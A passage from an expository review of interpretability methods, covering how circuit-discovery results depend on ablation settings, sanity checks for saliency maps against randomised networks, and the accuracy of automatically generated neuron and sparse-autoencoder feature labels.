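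Li and Subramani also compared two automatic scoring methods and found that changing the method altered the component circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 23% on average, while the circuits one method found for two different tasks overlapped by 56% on average.

### How the settings change the answer

Researchers had known for some time that circuit tests are sensitive to their settings. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, break an ablation test down into six choices:

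- the level of detail, such as heads or neurons
- whether to ablate whole components or single connections
- the replacement value
- the positions in the text to ablate
- whether to destroy a signal or restore it
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same set of choices.

Miller and colleagues then retested the 26-head circuit, which Wang and colleagues had found to keep 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially, and ablating at every word position lowered it. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Others gave scores below 0%, meaning that it favoured the wrong name. Miller and colleagues note that such scores would have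 made the original researchers much less confident and might have led them to a different circuit.

A circuit's score even depends on whether researchers average across sentences before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. Averaging first gives 3 for both, a score of 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 200% and 80%, which average to 140%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, while Miller and colleagues calculated the percentages first and got substantially higher scores on the same circuit.

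They also show that two tests can disagree without either being wrong. They used a tiny network built directly from a known program that computes what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries only each character's position. Setting that connection to zero removes the position and breaks the program, so by this test the connection belongs in the circuit. Replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every input, so by this second test it does not belong. The right circuit depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task. Two such circuits conflict only when researchers present each as the circuit for the behaviour without saying what they counted as part of the task.

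When Mahale varied the settings together on the indirect object task, the resulting statements about a circuit's layers and size disagreed in 73.2% of pairs, as described earlier. Ignoring size, 47.9% of the statements named the early layers, 43.6% the late layers and 8.5% the middle ones. The chance that two randomly chosen statements name different layers follows from these shares:

1 − (0.479² + 0.436² + 0.085²) ≈ 0.573

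Mahale's other comparisons show how much of the disagreement comes from size:

| What Mahale compared | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| Layers and size | 73.2% |
| Layers and size, same measure of success | 59.4% |
| Layers only | 57.3% |
| Layers only, circuits of equal size | 27.1% |
| Layers only, random circuits of equal size | 38.2% |

Size matters so much because the circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000, which is nearly a third of the connections in the model. All 2,067 of the largest circuits led to the same "early layers" statement, so much of the apparent conflict is between very large circuits and small ones.

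The last row of the table is a null baseline, for which Mahale drew connections at random and derived statements from them in the same way. Discovered circuits disagreed less often than random circuits of the same size, so the analyses did pick up some information about the model. Without the control for size, random circuits disagreed less often, in 67.7% of pairs against 73.2% for discovered ones. This reversal is an artefact, because any large random circuit touches every component and so always gives the same statement.

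Mahale fixed the plan and the thresholds before running the main analysis, which made it harder to pick a striking result afterwards. But the rule for choosing a circuit's size excluded more than half of the combinations, from 0.3% under one measure of success to 78% under another. The 73.2% covers only the combinations that remained, and a different rule could give a different figure. Mahale planned a replication on a second model but had not run it when the paper appeared.

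### When different circuits may be the same mechanism

Two circuits with different connections might still carry out the same computation, in which case the disagreement about location matters less. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in a task where the model must copy a word that followed the same sequence earlier in the text. They kept the task and the search method fixed and varied only how common the words were, which produced 75 circuits across five models.

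The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but connections found only with one group of words also improved performance on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with the same group of words gave different circuits. Without these results, an analyst could easily have concluded that the model handles rare words with a special mechanism. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow two separate rules, and the tests told the two rules apart.

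To test this objection, Mahale checked whether the circuits in the grid behaved alike. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of sentences. Two unrelated circuits with the same accuracies would agree almost as often by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. Mahale concluded that the circuits are not interchangeable.

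That conclusion is weaker for some circuits than for others. The smallest circuits were right only about half the time, so they hardly did the task and there was little shared behaviour to find. The largest were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of sentences, so a low kappa for them means mainly that their few mistakes fell on different sentences. Both studies can be right, because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only the words, while Mahale changed the method.

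Some of the variation is noise. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeatedly resampled the sentences used to find a circuit and reran the search. Across three models and three tasks, the resulting circuits overlapped by 56% on average. They distinguish this instability from non-identifiability, which would remain even with unlimited data. We would expect unstable results if several circuits fit equally well, but small samples or rough approximations could also cause them.

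Better methods can remove part of the noise. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, developed a scoring method whose circuits are at least as stable under resampling as the standard method's, and often more stable. The circuits still differed when the task was phrased differently. When GPT-2 small had to match a verb to a singular or plural subject, the sentence templates fell into two groups, and the circuits for one group had almost no overlap with those for the other. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates. If so, two analysts who each studied one template could report different circuits and both be right, but either would be wrong to claim that their circuit covers the whole task.

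### Stopping at the expected answer

Psychologists call this kind of freedom "researcher degrees of freedom". *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes how researchers can adjust many reasonable-looking choices until a desired pattern appears, sometimes without realising it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares interpretability with psychology during its replication crisis, when questionable research practices had produced many false positives.

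In circuit analysis, this could happen innocently. An analyst expects a behaviour to be located in the late layers, but the first analysis points to the early ones. The analyst reasonably suspects the ablation method and switches to another published one. When the new result points to the late layers, the analyst stops. The analyst would never have questioned the first method if it had given that result.

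Given the shares from Mahale's grid, an analyst who expected "late layers" and tried a randomly chosen combination of settings each time would have an 82% chance of getting that answer within three attempts. The chance would be 86% for an analyst who expected "early layers". Both could then report a circuit obtained with published settings.

Stopping this way also weakens the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single analysis points to the late layers with probability 0.6 if the behaviour arises there and 0.3 if it does not. The likelihood ratio is 2, so an analyst who starts at 50% confidence should move to 67%. If the analyst instead makes up to five independent attempts and reports the first one that points to the late layers, the chance of getting such a result is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%, if the hypothesis is true, and 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, if it is false. The likelihood ratio falls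 to about 1.2, and confidence should rise only to 54%. A reader who sees only the successful attempt will think the evidence is much stronger than it is.

These studies show that analysts have the opportunity to do this, but not that they take it. Mahale ran every combination regardless of the result, and Miller and colleagues retested circuits that others had published. The variety of settings that Miller and colleagues found in earlier work could also arise because researchers ask different questions and often keep their software's defaults. Evidence of bias would require records of what analysts tried and dropped, showing that they changed their settings more often after unwelcome results than after welcome ones. Such records are possible. Yavuz, for example, published a list of changes to the analysis, including one made after review that cut the number of questions with non-overlapping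 subsets in one model from 4 to 3.

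## Checking attribution maps against untrained networks

Mahale compared discovered circuits with random ones to find out how much of each result came from the model. Attribution maps need a similar control because a map can look right even when it comes from an untrained network.

### How a gradient becomes a picture

An image classifier gives each possible class a score. The simplest attribution map shows how much the score for one class would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. If S(x) is the score for image x, then

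gradient map = ∂S/∂x

with one value for every pixel. Backpropagation, the procedure that also works out how to adjust the weights during training, computes all these values in a single pass from the output back to the pixels.

In a model that only adds up weighted inputs, S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the map is (w₁, w₂) for every image. In a deep network the gradient varies from image to image, and the map usually looks like speckled noise. Researchers have developed many variants, most of which look clearer:

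- Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.
- Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a reference image, often plain black, to the real one, and multiplies the total by the difference between the two images.
- SmoothGrad averages the maps from several noisy copies of the image.
- GradCAM works with the activations of the last convolutional layer and gives a coarser map.
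- Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass at the network's ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. It sets negative gradients to zero there.
- Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps together.

Guided backpropagation produces maps with crisp outlines. Its map for a photograph of a bird shows the bird's outline, but a method that merely traced the strong lines in the photograph would produce the same picture. An analyst can still easily conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape, because a person would look at the bird too and nothing in the map suggests another explanation.

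Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, made this point with an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network. Its output closely resembled some attribution maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. The researchers warned that a person who reads such edges as an explanation of the prediction is "at risk of confirmation bias".

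### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests. The model randomisation test works as follows:

1. Compute a map for an image using the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Move down one layer at a time, replacing those weights too, until no trained weights remain.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

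If a method's maps depend on what the network learned, they should change when the network's weights are randomised. Adebayo and colleagues also ran a version of this test in which they randomised one layer and left the others trained.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" uses a label randomisation test to compare maps from a network trained on the true labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels, where a handwritten 0 might be labelled 7. The second network learned to get more than 95% of its training labels right, which it could do only by memorising them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. If the map of a CT scan looked the same whether the network had learned from true or shuffled diagnoses, it could not be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

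Adebayo and colleagues tested Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. They measured the similarity between maps in four ways. The first two were rank correlations, which measure how closely two maps agree on the order of the pixels by importance. One used the original scores, and the other used absolute values, which ignore whether a pixel counts for or against the class. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch. The fourth compares the directions of local edges.

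Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM failed, and their maps barely changed no matter how many layers were randomized. When the network was trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

The results for gradient × input and integrated gradients depended on the measure. The bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. But with signs included, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost immediately, a change that a user looking only at the bird's outline would miss. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) describes a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, who found that their method passes when the signs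 are kept.

### Why some maps redraw the input

Gradient × input maps show the digit's outline whatever the network's weights are, because a black background always scores zero. Suppose four pixels have brightness 0, 0, 0.5 and 1. If the trained network's gradients are 1, −1, 1 and −1, the map is 0, 0, 0.5, −1. If a random network's gradients are 1, 1, −1 and 1, the map is 0, 0, −0.5, 1. Every non-zero score has changed sign, but the absolute values are identical.

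Plain gradients can also pick out edges in an untrained network with a single convolutional layer. In the network Adebayo and colleagues analysed, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a uniform area, so the gradient is constant there. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge appears in the map.

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) gives a mathematical proof for guided backpropagation. It studies a network with one layer of random filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that responds to patches of the image that resemble it. On the backward pass, each filter that responded to a patch adds a copy of itself to the map, multiplied by a weight from the layer above.

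With random weights, about half of these multipliers are negative. In the plain gradient, the copies therefore largely cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation sets the negative multipliers to zero, so the remaining copies add up. All of these filters responded to the same patch, so they have the patch in common, and their random differences average out:

Σ max(vᵢ, 0) · wᵢ ≈ a multiple of y

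where y is the patch, wᵢ is a filter that responded to it, vᵢ is its multiplier, and the sum runs over all such filters. Repeating this across the image redraws the image.

Nie and colleagues prove that, in a network with random weights, the guided backpropagation map gets closer to the input image as the number of filters grows. For filters covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, on the order of a thousand are enough to bring the error below 0.1. They extend the argument to deeper random networks. In a trained network, they find that the map for a photograph of a tabby cat hardly changes when they compute it for other classes. However, the proof covers only random weights, and training can give some parts of the image more influence than others.

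### How the task affects the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images could make a good method fail the check. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing else for a network to respond to, so good maps of the trained and untrained networks should both highlight the digit. The two maps would match even though the method had described both networks correctly. ImageNet photographs may cause the same problem, since many show a single object in the centre.

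In statistical terms, the task is a confounder: it determines both what the trained network learned and which images appear in the test. Yona and Greenfeld therefore propose comparing maps across several tasks t, including artificial ones:

effect of training on the map of image x = Σₜ (map from network trained on t − map from untrained network) × P(t given x)

In one artificial task, they joined pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a chosen group of five classes. The baboon was irrelevant to the answer, so they knew roughly what a correct map should look like. The network reached about 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient each highlighted only the espresso in the trained network, but highlighted both objects in an untrained one.

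They got similar results with images of digits. In one experiment, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each image, then trained one network to identify what they had added and another to identify the digit. With both methods, each network's maps highlighted the object it needed for its task.

Guided backpropagation therefore passes on these tasks, which rules out the claim that its maps never depend on the trained weights. Yona and Greenfeld support this with example maps that they compared by eye, a kind of judgement Adebayo and colleagues distrust. But a map that merely looks good is much less likely to pass when the viewer knows which object the network needs. Yona and Greenfeld accept that explanations must depend on the model, but they worry that a fair version of the test may be too easy to help anyone choose between methods.

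### What top-down randomisation leaves in place

Binder and colleagues began with a conflict between two kinds of test. In one, they used blurred patches to cover the parts of an image that each method's map marked as most important, then measured how quickly the network's prediction weakened. Guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients on this test, even though it does badly on tests that randomise the network's weights.

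They trace part of the conflict to the similarity measure. For each patch, SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A method that ignored the network and printed fresh random noise each time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Plain gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so some of their success may have come from this.

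Starting the randomization at the output also leaves the lower layers trained for most of the test. If those layers filter out a patch of grass, the layers above can't make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should give the patch a low score both before and after the upper layers are randomized. Large activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a neuron, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. Binder and colleagues prove that if the group with large activations contributes positively, random weights have at most about a 3% chance of making the other group contribute more.

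In some networks, randomising a layer hardly changes the output. ResNets, for example, have skip connections that carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals. A faithful map ought to change little in that case. The randomisation test rewards maps that change, so a map could score better only by being less faithful.

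This objection is weaker once all the layers are random. Guided backpropagation failed even then in the original study, and the proof by Nie and colleagues explains why. Binder and colleagues agree that changing a model's parameters should change its explanations. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass. They note that occlusion tests have problems too, because covering parts of an image creates pictures unlike those the network was trained on.

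### Revised tests and recent results

Binder and colleagues suggest leaving out inputs that the network ignores, and measuring only the part of the explanation that does not come through skip connections. They admit that such changes are hard to define in general and may have to differ between architectures. Other researchers have replaced the similarity score. One revised test, which *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) uses, measures how much more complex a map becomes when the whole network is random:

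score = (complexity with random weights − complexity with trained weights) / complexity with trained weights

Complexity is measured as entropy, which is high when a map's values are spread widely. If it rises from 4 to 5, the score is 0.25. A method that always produces noise should score about zero, because its maps are as complex before randomization as after. This version therefore removes the advantage that noise had under SSIM. The same study also compares a network's maps for two different classes, which can reveal methods that produce the same map regardless of class. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes another revision, which averages the results over noisy copies of each image to make them more stable.

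The result also depends on which layers are randomised and how similarity is measured. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tested one method on a comparison between a picture of a bee and one of a fly. When the researchers randomised only the fourth layer, the new map had a correlation of 0.92 with the original. When they randomised every layer from the top down to that one, the correlation was 0.02. For a vision transformer, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found more similarity with ordinary correlation than with rank correlation.

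In 2026 researchers were still using the original test despite its known problems. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applied it to new attribution methods while warning that similarity scores can stay deceptively high. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, used it as an extra check on several methods of their own. They randomised the last three layers of an image classifier and got these results, among others:

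| Method | Rank correlation with original map | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP (new, at an early layer) | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Deconvolution (a relative of guided backpropagation) | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Plain gradient | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Gradient × input | 0.08 | 0.62 |

The SplitLRP maps changed more than the gradient × input maps when measured by SSIM, but did not change at all when measured by rank correlation. Zimmermann and Loho accept that SplitLRP is insensitive to the last layers and attribute this to how it handles very large gradients, but they still propose it because it does well on other measures.

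They also say that their other new methods, SplitCAM and SplitGrad, changed more than all the older ones, particularly by rank correlation and SSIM. Their figures support this for SSIM but not for rank correlation, where gradient × input scored 0.08 and no version of the new methods scored below 0.096. Guided backpropagation is one of the strongest older methods in their main comparison, but they do not report its results with randomised weights.

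### Replacement values change the ranking

Zimmermann and Loho chose the layer and settings for many of the methods partly by how well the maps matched an outline of the object. A plain cut-out of the object gets a perfect score on both of their measures of this match, which makes it the most plausible map possible, although it contains no information about the network. Another test replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the image's average colour and measures how fast the class score falls. The cut-out scored 1.05 on this test, worse than a random map's 1.59. The random map may have done better partly because it scatters the replaced pixels, which could disrupt the whole image.

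Tests that remove pixels need a value to replace them with, called the baseline. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They used a deletion test, which removes pixels in order of importance and scores methods higher when their maps make the class score fall quickly. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on whether the baseline was zeros, an average value, noise or something else.

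Even in a linear model, two attribution maps can rank pixels differently and both be correct. Suppose the score is 3x₁ + x₂, with pixel values x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the score by 3, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 5, so x₂ appears more important, as it does in the gradient × input map. If the test instead adds the same amount of noise to either pixel, x₁ changes the score three times as much, which matches the ranking in the plain gradient map. The rankings differ because the maps measure the effects of different changes to the input.

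The reverse test, insertion, starts from an image made entirely of replacement values and adds the most important pixels first. Its rankings were more stable, but Picard and colleagues found that 80% of its score came from images very unlike those the network normally handles. None of the usual replacement values removed information well while keeping the images realistic. They propose generating an image that produces no activity in the network's second-to-last layer. This improved the trade-off, but each network needs its own image.

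The reference image in integrated gradients raises the same issue. If the reference image is black, every black pixel in the input gets a score of exactly zero, no matter how much the network depends on them.

### What a pass or a fail supports

If a method's maps stay the same when the network's behaviour has changed completely, they cannot be evidence about what that network learned. They may still reflect its architecture, and they may happen to highlight the right region. Before rejecting the method altogether, an analyst should check that the maps also stay the same with signed scores, under more than one similarity measure, and on images where a trained and an untrained network ought to rely on different things.

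Passing the test supports a much weaker conclusion than failing it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the test "the bare minimum requirement", and random noise can pass it. Adebayo and colleagues offered the tests as checks to run before using a method. Researchers can make similar comparisons for features inside a network.

Comparing a map with one from an untrained network also rarely tests the rival explanation that the analyst needs to rule out. For example, a network might recognise a bird species by the bird itself or by the branches where it usually perches. The analyst needs to know how often the map would highlight the bird if the network relied on the branches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this happens 60% of the time, compared with 90% if the network relies on the bird. A map that highlights the bird then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which should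 raise an analyst's confidence that the network relies on the bird from 50% to only 60%. Tasks like the espresso and baboon pairs can provide these percentages, because the researcher knows which object the task requires the network to use.

Several methods may pass this check and still disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe an earlier study of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that every method depends on assumptions about what importance means, so the disagreement isn't necessarily an error. But it lets an analyst try several respectable methods and keep the map that looks right. None of these studies recorded how often analysts do this.

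*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) gives a recent example from networks that plan delivery routes. Altering the input that the gradient map ranked highest changed the network's next decision 47% to 49% of the time in trained networks and 12% to 27% of the time in copies with random weights, so the gradient maps passed the check. In the trained networks, integrated gradients and a third method, DeepLIFT, scored within two percentage points of the gradient on this measure. Yet for one type of network, the gradient maps gave about 60% of the importance to vehicle capacity and customer demand, while integrated gradients gave the largest share, over 40%, to delivery times. A dispatcher could therefore choose whichever of these two methods matched their own view of whether capacity or delivery times matter more, and cite nearly the same score in support of either choice.

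## Naming what a neuron or feature represents

An attribution map shows which parts of an input affected the output. To explain the steps in between, researchers also need to know what the units inside the network respond to. They usually run a large collection of text or images through the network, list the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, look for something those inputs share, and write a short label such as "days of the week".

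This is a positive test, since the analyst looks where the label should hold, but it is even weaker than trying new pictures of dogs on a supposed dog-face unit. Every input on the list has already activated the unit, so none can expose a mistake by leaving it inactive, as a new picture could.

Two kinds of error can therefore go unnoticed. A label has false positives if it covers inputs that do not activate the unit. It has misses if it leaves out other inputs that activate the unit, perhaps because they activate it more weakly or are rare in the collection.

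### One neuron with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a neuron's label can depend on which collection of text the analyst uses. They studied BERT, a Google language model whose final layer represents a sentence as 768 numbers, and treated each number as the activation of one neuron.

The researchers first looked at neuron 221 using 164,246 questions from Quora. The questions that activated it most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. In 58,645 passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with a date and reported a historical event. In 198,085 sentences from online novels, the top examples had characters pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone using only one of these collections would have found a clear label for the neuron, but the other two would have contradicted it. The researchers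 had used a single collection in their pilot experiments, where many neurons seemed to have clear meanings.

To find out how common this was, they added a fourth collection, a random sample of Wikipedia, and showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction (an arbitrary weighted mixture of all 768 neurons), or ten sentences picked at random. Annotators knew which collection a set came from but not how the researchers had chosen its sentences. Two annotators judged whether the sentences in each set shared a pattern, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length.

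| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random selection | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The annotators agreed on a pattern far more often in top sentences than in random ones, so they were not simply imagining the patterns. But random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did. Finding a pattern is therefore almost no evidence that a neuron is a more meaningful unit than an arbitrary mixture of neurons (the likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.82, or about 1). Each neuron's pattern also varied with the text, averaging 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

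Two of the three reasons Bolukbasi and colleagues give for the illusion concern BERT's activation space. First, the collections occupy separate regions of the space, so the sentences furthest along any direction come from a different region in each collection. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out are often neighbours and resemble each other. Similarly, the ten most northerly houses in one country may all stand in a fishing village, and those in another may belong to miners, even though "north" means neither "fishing" nor "mining".

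The third reason is annotator error. At least one of the six annotators saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets, and individual annotators reported from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set. This shows that annotators readily see patterns, but it isn't evidence of confirmation bias, because they had no particular label in mind.

A few unusual sentences also accounted for many of the results. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top sentence for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of the Quora questions filled 48% of the top places. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most unusual 10%.

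Some directions in BERT did have a stable meaning, but most of the regularities found in one collection did not extend to the other three. The researchers checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation increased. Within a single collection, this was true of 23% to 30% of the pairs of neurons and words, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It was true in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, still far more than expected by chance. The study covers one model and mainly its last layer, although an informal look at two earlier layers suggested the same problem.

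### Labels written and scored by a language model

Large networks have too many neurons for people to label by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the work at OpenAI using GPT-4:

1. GPT-4 sees passages that activate a neuron, with the activation at each token (a word or part of a word), and writes a label.
2. GPT-4 then sees only the label and predicts the neuron's activation at each token of some test passages.
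3. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

OpenAI labelled about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. In an announcement reposted by AI Singapore (2024), OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. Only about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, had a label that scored at least 0.8.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of these top labels for both kinds of error. To look for false positives, they had another language model, GPT-3.5, list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put them into sentences. To look for misses, they searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered them. They calculated two measures:

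precision = inputs that fit the label and activate the neuron ÷ all inputs that fit the label

recall = inputs that fit the label and activate the neuron ÷ all inputs that activate the neuron

Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, so on average, a neuron stayed inactive for about a third of the inputs that fit its label, and half of the inputs that activated it did not fit. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to Wednesday but not Thursday, and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

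The labels still contained information, because labels paired with random neurons predicted almost nothing. Huang and colleagues also counted any activation above zero as a response, so some of the misses may be weak responses that the label was not meant to describe. But among these top labels, a higher GPT-4 score did not mean fewer errors.

The way GPT-4's score chooses its test passages helps explain this. It used ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is

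1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

The other 99.5% of the time, the random passages can't reveal the mistake, so the label can get a perfect score. A test that samples from the label would use "2001" about half the time and find the error immediately. Positive tests like this one work well here because the label is too broad.

Vague wording makes labels harder to refute. More than 30% of the labels in the OpenAI data contain the phrase "related to". Another label, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves it unclear whether a question mark counts. An analyst who likes the label can read it broadly if the unit responds to question marks and narrowly if it doesn't.

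A neuron's label can be accurate even if the network doesn't use the neuron for the labelled concept. Huang and colleagues tested for such use with patching, and on most tasks, patching neurons chosen by their labels had no more effect than patching randomly chosen ones.

### Scoring methods in current use

Researchers now apply automatic labelling mainly to the features of sparse autoencoders, which respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons do. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, argue that a good label should let a reader tell text that activates a feature from text that does not. They propose five scores:

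- **Detection:** a language model reads the label and decides which passages activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing:** the passages have some tokens marked, and the model decides whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature.
- **Surprisal:** the label should make activating passages easier for a language model to predict.
- **Embedding:** a program compares the label with each passage, much as a search engine compares a query with documents.
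- **Intervention:** researchers alter the feature and test whether the label describes the change in the text that the network writes.

A label can score well on detection by describing the right kind of passage but not the right word, and it can score well on fuzzing by identifying a common word but not its context. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one score.

They also show that the choice of examples affects the label. Labels based only on the strongest activations were specific but failed on weaker ones. Labels based on the full range covered more of the feature's behaviour but were sometimes too broad to be useful. Testing labels only on the strongest activations would have hidden the failures on weaker ones.

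Intervening on a feature can show what it represents when the inputs that activate it don't make this clear. For example, one feature makes the model write words about reputation, but the passages that activate it have no simple description. An analyst who looked only at those passages might give the feature a poor label or conclude that it has no clear meaning.

Random test passages remain a weak point. Suppose a feature activates on one passage in 10,000, and its label fits that passage and nine others. The label's precision on ordinary text is only 10%. If a detection test uses 50 activating passages and 50 random inactive ones, the expected number of inactive passages that fit the label is only

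50 × 9/9,999 ≈ 0.05

The label will therefore usually get a perfect score. The solution is to include hard negatives, passages that resemble the activating ones but leave the feature inactive. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes them from passages where a similar feature is active. It also uses separate articles for writing and testing labels, includes weak activations as well as strong ones, and has two language models test each other's labels. This last step prevents a model from scoring its own labels, although both models may be biased towards the same plausible-sounding ones.

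*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a finer test, in which a model predicts how strongly each document activates the feature, with inactive documents as one category. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats every label as a hypothesis that should be tested with controls matched to the claim. For example, a feature said to represent a grammatical contrast should still respond when the words change but the grammar does not.

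Testing features one at a time can also miss errors. *DECODE* (2026) describes feature absorption, in which a feature seems to follow a concept but has arbitrary exceptions where a different feature activates instead. Each feature looks clean by itself, so an analyst would have to examine them together to notice the exceptions. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that one label may accurately describe many features, in which case an analyst cannot tell from the label which of them the network relies on for a particular behaviour.

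### Readable features in untrained networks

Labels can score well even when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this with Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared trained networks with random ones, as in the randomisation tests for attribution maps. They trained sparse autoencoders on both, had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored the labels by fuzzing.

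The random networks came in three versions: one with Pythia's weights from before training, one with all the trained weights replaced by random numbers of similar size, and one that kept only the trained token embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the network. A further control kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, so no token had a consistent representation.

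In the largest model, the labels for the trained and random networks scored similarly, while those for the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest model. Heap and colleagues also note that earlier researchers found clear differences in one-layer language models and in models trained on chess games.

A high average score therefore does not show that the features come from training. An analyst who saw only the trained network could easily take a page of sensible labels as evidence of what it had learned.

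### What a random network passes on

These labels can still be correct. A random network encodes a word as the same numbers at its input every time the word appears, and its layers can preserve much of that structure. If a feature responds to the word "return", the label "return" is correct whether or not the network has learned anything.

Heap and colleagues show why with a simplified model. Suppose each input x combines a few items from a long list:

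x = Dz + noise

where z says how strongly each item is present and is mostly zeros, and the columns of D are the directions that represent the items. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The directions have changed, but z has not, so a sparse autoencoder may still recover the items. This supports the defence that the method finds real structure, which comes from the text and not from training. In the control, scores fell to near chance once words had no consistent representation, which fits this account.

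But inherited structure may be only part of the explanation. In small experiments, random networks made even unstructured noise look more like combinations of a few items. Heap and colleagues do not determine which effect matters more in language models.

They propose measuring how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of its total activation that falls on token t, the spread is the entropy

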